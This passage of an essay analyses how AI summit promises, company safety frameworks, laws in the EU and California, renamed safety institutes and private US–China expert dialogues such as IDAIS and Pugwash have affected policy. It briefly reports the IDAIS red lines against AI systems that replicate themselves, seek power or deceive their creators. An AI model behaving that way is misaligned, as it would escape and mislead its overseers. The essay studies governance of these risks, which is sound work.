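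It is too early to judge whether the code changes behaviour, because the Commission began enforcing these parts of the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, so governments can postpone legal deadlines as well as voluntary ones.

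### Into Californian law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Developers that substantially change their framework must publish the new version and their reasons, much as the Seoul text called for. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

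Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model until outside experts have tested it for help with biological weapons. In 2024 the company could have skipped the test and risked some bad press. In California it can now be fined for skipping it, but it can still delete the promise, publish an explanation and release the next model untested. The law requires companies to keep their promises but doesn't specify what they must promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The timing doesn't prove the law was the reason, but the law did not prevent the change.

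The link to Seoul is weaker in California than in Europe. An earlier Californian bill proposed compulsory safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the governor vetoed it that September. By 2025 most of the large American developers had published a framework, partly because of the summit's deadline, so a law requiring one looked less radical. The Future of Life Institute also lists laws in New York and Illinois as relevant to companies' safety practices, so the requirement is no longer unique to California.

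Britain has been slower than either, despite its role in the first two summits. After the 2024 election, its government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

### The safety institutes and their new names

The Bletchley summit also helped to create government AI safety institutes. Britain turned a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023 into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes should cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the same eleven as members of the resulting international network. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy were not members.

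Companies had agreed at Bletchley that the institutes would test new models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of the four main developers had not given the British institute the promised access by April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that let the American institute examine their models. Wang and colleagues found no other company among the 16 they studied with a comparable arrangement for sharing information with the US government.

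The British institute also helped companies with the Seoul promise. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, which Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson wrote for the institute, explains how to write an effective safety framework. Staff were therefore working on a summit promise between meetings.

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from bias towards threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to be industry's contact point in government and also examine foreign models for security risks. The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

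The institutes survived because governments could adapt them. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful to an administration whether it worries about safety or about China. An institute with a budget and specialists is also harder to abandon than a paragraph in a declaration. But the summits did not control what governments did with the institutes afterwards, and the American one still counts as a surviving result of Bletchley even though it rejects its original purpose.

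### The thresholds governments never agreed

In Seoul, a day after the companies signed their commitments, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. They appear never to have published any. The companies' own thresholds were supposed to take account of their home governments' views and align with relevant international agreements, but with no agreed thresholds to align with, each company chose its own. The EU and California both require developers to define thresholds, but neither sets a common one.

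This is the most informative comparison in the record because both promises came from the same summit, concerned the same subject and had the same deadline. The openness of the forum therefore cannot explain why one led to twelve documents and the other to none.

Each company could publish a framework on its own, but the governments had to agree with one another. Observers could name the companies that missed the deadline, whereas if 28 signatories fail to produce a joint text, none of them is clearly at fault. The governments had also worded their promise more cautiously, and the American administration changed before the deadline.

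### Five conditions for an effect

These cases suggest five conditions under which a forum's promise affects policy. There are too few cases to test the conditions properly, and several conditions usually changed together.

| Promise | Who had to deliver | Deadline | Legal use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (Seoul) | Each company | February 2025 | EU and California | 12 of 20 published |
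| White House commitments | Each company | None | None | Public evidence for about half |
| Hiroshima reports | Each company | Reporting rounds | None | About 20 organisations took part |
| Testing before release (Bletchley) | Companies and institutes | None | None at first | Slow and partial access |
| Shared thresholds (Seoul) | 28 signatories together | February 2025 | None | Nothing published |

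There is fairly good evidence that promises are more likely to be kept and become law when they name a specific deliverable. The frameworks were easier to check than vague White House promises, and lawmakers could write them into a statute. But the shared thresholds were also a named deliverable, so naming one is not enough. It seems to matter at least as much that one identifiable company or government can produce it.

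At least seven frameworks appeared around the Paris summit deadline and none in the rest of 2025. This is strong evidence that the deadline affected the timing, but weaker evidence that the frameworks would not have existed without it. One drawback was that companies that missed the deadline had no second date to meet.

Of the possible reasons promises are kept, checks by the next summit's host have the weakest support, because they have hardly happened. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories just before the Paris summit, but not which signatories had published a framework. METR and the Midas Project checked instead and produced a public list of defaulters, but it did not get Zhipu or Mistral to comply. A government might have had more influence, as the leaders at the nuclear security summits seem to have had over one another,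 but no AI summit has tried having a government check.

A regulator able to use a forum's text can turn a voluntary practice into a duty, as Europe and California show. Whether companies then behave more safely is still unknown, since enforcement has barely begun. Regulators can also act without any text from a forum, and one such action affected a company more directly than any summit promise has. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's new model Fable 5, issuing the order within days of the model's release.

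The evidence is mixed on whether promises are more likely to be kept when the most important governments take part. The three Chinese signatories published nothing, and most Chinese developers never signed, which suggests that a promise made to Britain and South Korea has little influence on a company under Beijing's authority. American companies did respond, but US participation did not secure the shared thresholds, and a change of government in Washington altered the institutes. The EU and California acted without US federal support. In those cases, the important factor was legal power over companies that want to do business there, which California has even though it has no seat at any summit.

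## Private expert dialogues and what experts expect

Track II dialogues are private, like closed negotiations between governments, but their participants do not speak for their governments. If experts from rival countries agree in private on things their governments still refuse, the presence of an audience is probably not the main thing stopping the governments.

The comparison is rough because experts choose to attend and lose nothing by conceding a point. It is still the closest available thing to a test of the effect of privacy alone.

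### How a private dialogue works

Usually one institution in each country invites its own delegation. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical meeting, the eighth in its series, held in Beijing over four days in October 2025. The delegates were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry.

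The discussions are off the record, so a delegate can try out an idea without the press reporting it. Some organisers take further precautions. Two Americans involved in a 2024 meeting about military AI, held in Thailand with Chinese experts, asked DefenseScoop (2024) to publish nothing until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

Delegates often finish by agreeing on a joint statement, which they may publish with a list of names. Like a summit declaration, the statement shows what everybody could accept but not who objected to what.

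Participants then brief officials at home. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says governments keep "total deniability" and can take up or reject an idea. He adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour discussions and rely on others to hold them.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports twelve rounds of that dialogue since October 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 were just as private but lasted one round. Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass calls that round "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Track II may last longer partly because it matters less. Foundations fund it, and a government that wants to show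 anger over Taiwan gains little by cancelling a meeting of professors.

*Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, warns that participants in private meetings could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI systems or reveal what their own country's systems can do.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known dialogue series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao, who is China's only Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined later. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with a different partner each time. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS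 London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

| Meeting | Main message of the statement |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should act together on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Humans must keep control of advanced AI |
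| London, April 2026 | States should stop AI from helping criminals and terrorists mount cyber and biological attacks |

These texts are much more specific than anything from the AI summits since Seoul. The Beijing statement, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The London statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that people with minimal resources will get some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. It calls on governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release possibly delayed, and to fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments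 alone".

The scientists took three days to agree that thresholds should exist but, like the ministers in Seoul, they didn't set any. Many of the best-known participants had warned about extreme risks before the meeting. Their agreement shows that Chinese and Western scientists can share a view of the danger, but not that their governments would accept the same limits.

### Have governments used the statements?

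On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. In Venice they presented their proposals to former heads of state. Zhang, who helped to found the series, says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations, but he does not name a specific policy or regulation.

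Documented uses are more modest. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the first two statements in its notes, so a UN agency has at least read them, but the citation doesn't show that anyone changed a rule because of them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association offers better evidence. A group of Chinese experts launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews. Its leading figures include Yao and the Tsinghua professor and government adviser Xue Lan, who both took part in IDAIS. Singer and his co-authors think that AI safety became a more legitimate subject in China because such people appeared in international forums and publications. But their examples are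 the open summit at Bletchley Park and a public statement on extinction risk, so private dialogue deserves only part of the credit. They also think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a voice abroad. As of mid-2025 the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself.

It is unclear what led Presidents Biden and Xi to endorse human control of nuclear launches in November 2024. Participants in the private Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue point out, in an event transcript from Brookings (2025), that they had agreed on the principle before the presidents endorsed it. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks in Geneva instead. But Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China was already showing signs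 of being receptive a year before the pledge, and the idea had been public since 2022. The private dialogue began in 2019, so it could have helped to produce that receptiveness, but the dates are also consistent with the other explanations.

It is also nearly impossible to tell whose briefing influenced the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026, because the idea was so common. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's counterpart in the dialogue, had recommended ways to communicate about AI incidents. So had many others, and the scientists in Venice had proposed incident reporting in 2024.

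### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Historians have had longer to study the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival blocs since 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences' most cited success is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one.

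One reason to ban missile defences is that they can encourage a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one side fires all its warheads, 800 get through, and the other side's defence hardly matters. But if a side strikes first and destroys 800 enemy warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the 200 that remain. Each side would then have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Even before a crisis, each would have a reason to build more warheads, since that is the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence.

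American scientists developed this argument themselves and used Pugwash to persuade their Soviet colleagues. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks each step of this account, relying heavily on archival work by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. It finds strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of their delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. There is only weak evidence that these scientists then persuaded their leaders, partly because the Soviet government revealed so little about how it made decisions.

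In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) more confidently credits Pugwash and a smaller US–Soviet study group with a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side of the smaller group from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig argues that the scientists needed this group because the main Pugwash conferences were too large to be effective. His argument supports small, repeated meetings, but it is weaker evidence for privacy because the large conferences did not seek publicity either.

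Sceptics object that the governments listened because the advice suited them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued the treaty for several reasons, including military advantage. Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control success, and they may have already concluded that a working defence was impossible, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty. According to the case study, it is about equally likely that they still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. On that estimate, there is a roughly even chance that the most famous success of Track II diplomacy made no difference to whether Moscow agreed.

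I find no way around this objection in the record, but it leaves the meetings some value.

A government that wants an agreement still needs a workable idea and people who can explain it. By the late 1960s the scientists had supplied both, but they could not create the opportunity for an agreement.

Pugwash was also less independent than it looked. The Soviet government tried to direct its delegation and followed the discussions, and a KGB agent attended. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) add in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that American members were at times in close contact with the White House, and that China controlled its delegates too. The meetings excluded the public more effectively than they excluded governments, so even this case does not fully separate privacy from authority.

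### The ChinaTalk survey

Experts' forecasts are another kind of evidence. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a small survey by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who did the research as a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. He asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official US–China dialogue on AI safety. Seven respondents were former US officials who had joined government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six were involved in Track II work on AI safety.

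Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant how likely official talks were to lead to meaningful progress, given how often such talks fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it would work. The former officials put only two of the twelve topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

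Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

The first three overlap a lot, since a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen falls under all of them. They are also the main concerns of the London statement. Yet the former officials rated none of the three above 50% for feasibility, so their position comes from high value scores or from the other group's higher feasibility ratings. Nuclear risk is the only topic on both lists, perhaps because the two governments have already agreed on a sentence about it.

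The officials had reasons for their pessimism. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line. A 2015 agreement against commercial hacking depended on each side's "intent", and neither side trusted the other to judge it.

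Kimmel suggests that governments first ask for public comments on the agenda, as Washington did for a new US–China trade board, and keep the decisions for themselves, rather than close the talks fully. The comments would bring in knowledge from companies and scientists without making negotiators bargain in front of them.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

There were only thirteen respondents, so if one member of the Track II group changed a score from 2 to 5, that group's average would rise by half a point. If scores within each group typically varied by about one point, the groups' averages on a topic would have to differ by roughly 1.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap across nearly all the topics is stronger evidence of a real difference, but the same people rated every topic, so a few habitual optimists could have produced much of it.

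Kimmel found the respondents through his own contacts and their referrals, and took some of the topics from a paper on "promising" subjects for such dialogues. None of the former officials was Chinese, although feasibility depends just as much on the Chinese government. The survey is a reasonable guide to where experienced Americans would start, but its scores are not tested probabilities.

People who attend Track II meetings may also overrate what those meetings can achieve, because those who find them useless tend to stop going. The remaining participants see rivals become friendlier and officials listen politely, but they can't see what the officials would have done otherwise. Participants may also need to persuade a funder or a government that the work is worthwhile. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, credited its proposals with six arms-control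 agreements (quoted in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste). According to Evangelista, he was seeking to justify continued state support. In a more recent book on Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call its impact on world politics "modest".

Former officials, by contrast, could be too pessimistic. They remember their own talks collapsing, and may underrate the chances of progress on a subject that both governments have become more worried about since those officials left office.

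Dated forecasts would help settle which group judges better. Suppose a Track II participant gives a 70% chance that the two governments will publish a joint text on biological misuse by the end of 2027, and a former official gives 20%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If no text appears, the participant scores 0.49 and the official 0.04. If one does, they score 0.09 and 0.64. A reliable comparison would take a few dozen such questions, because a single result proves little.
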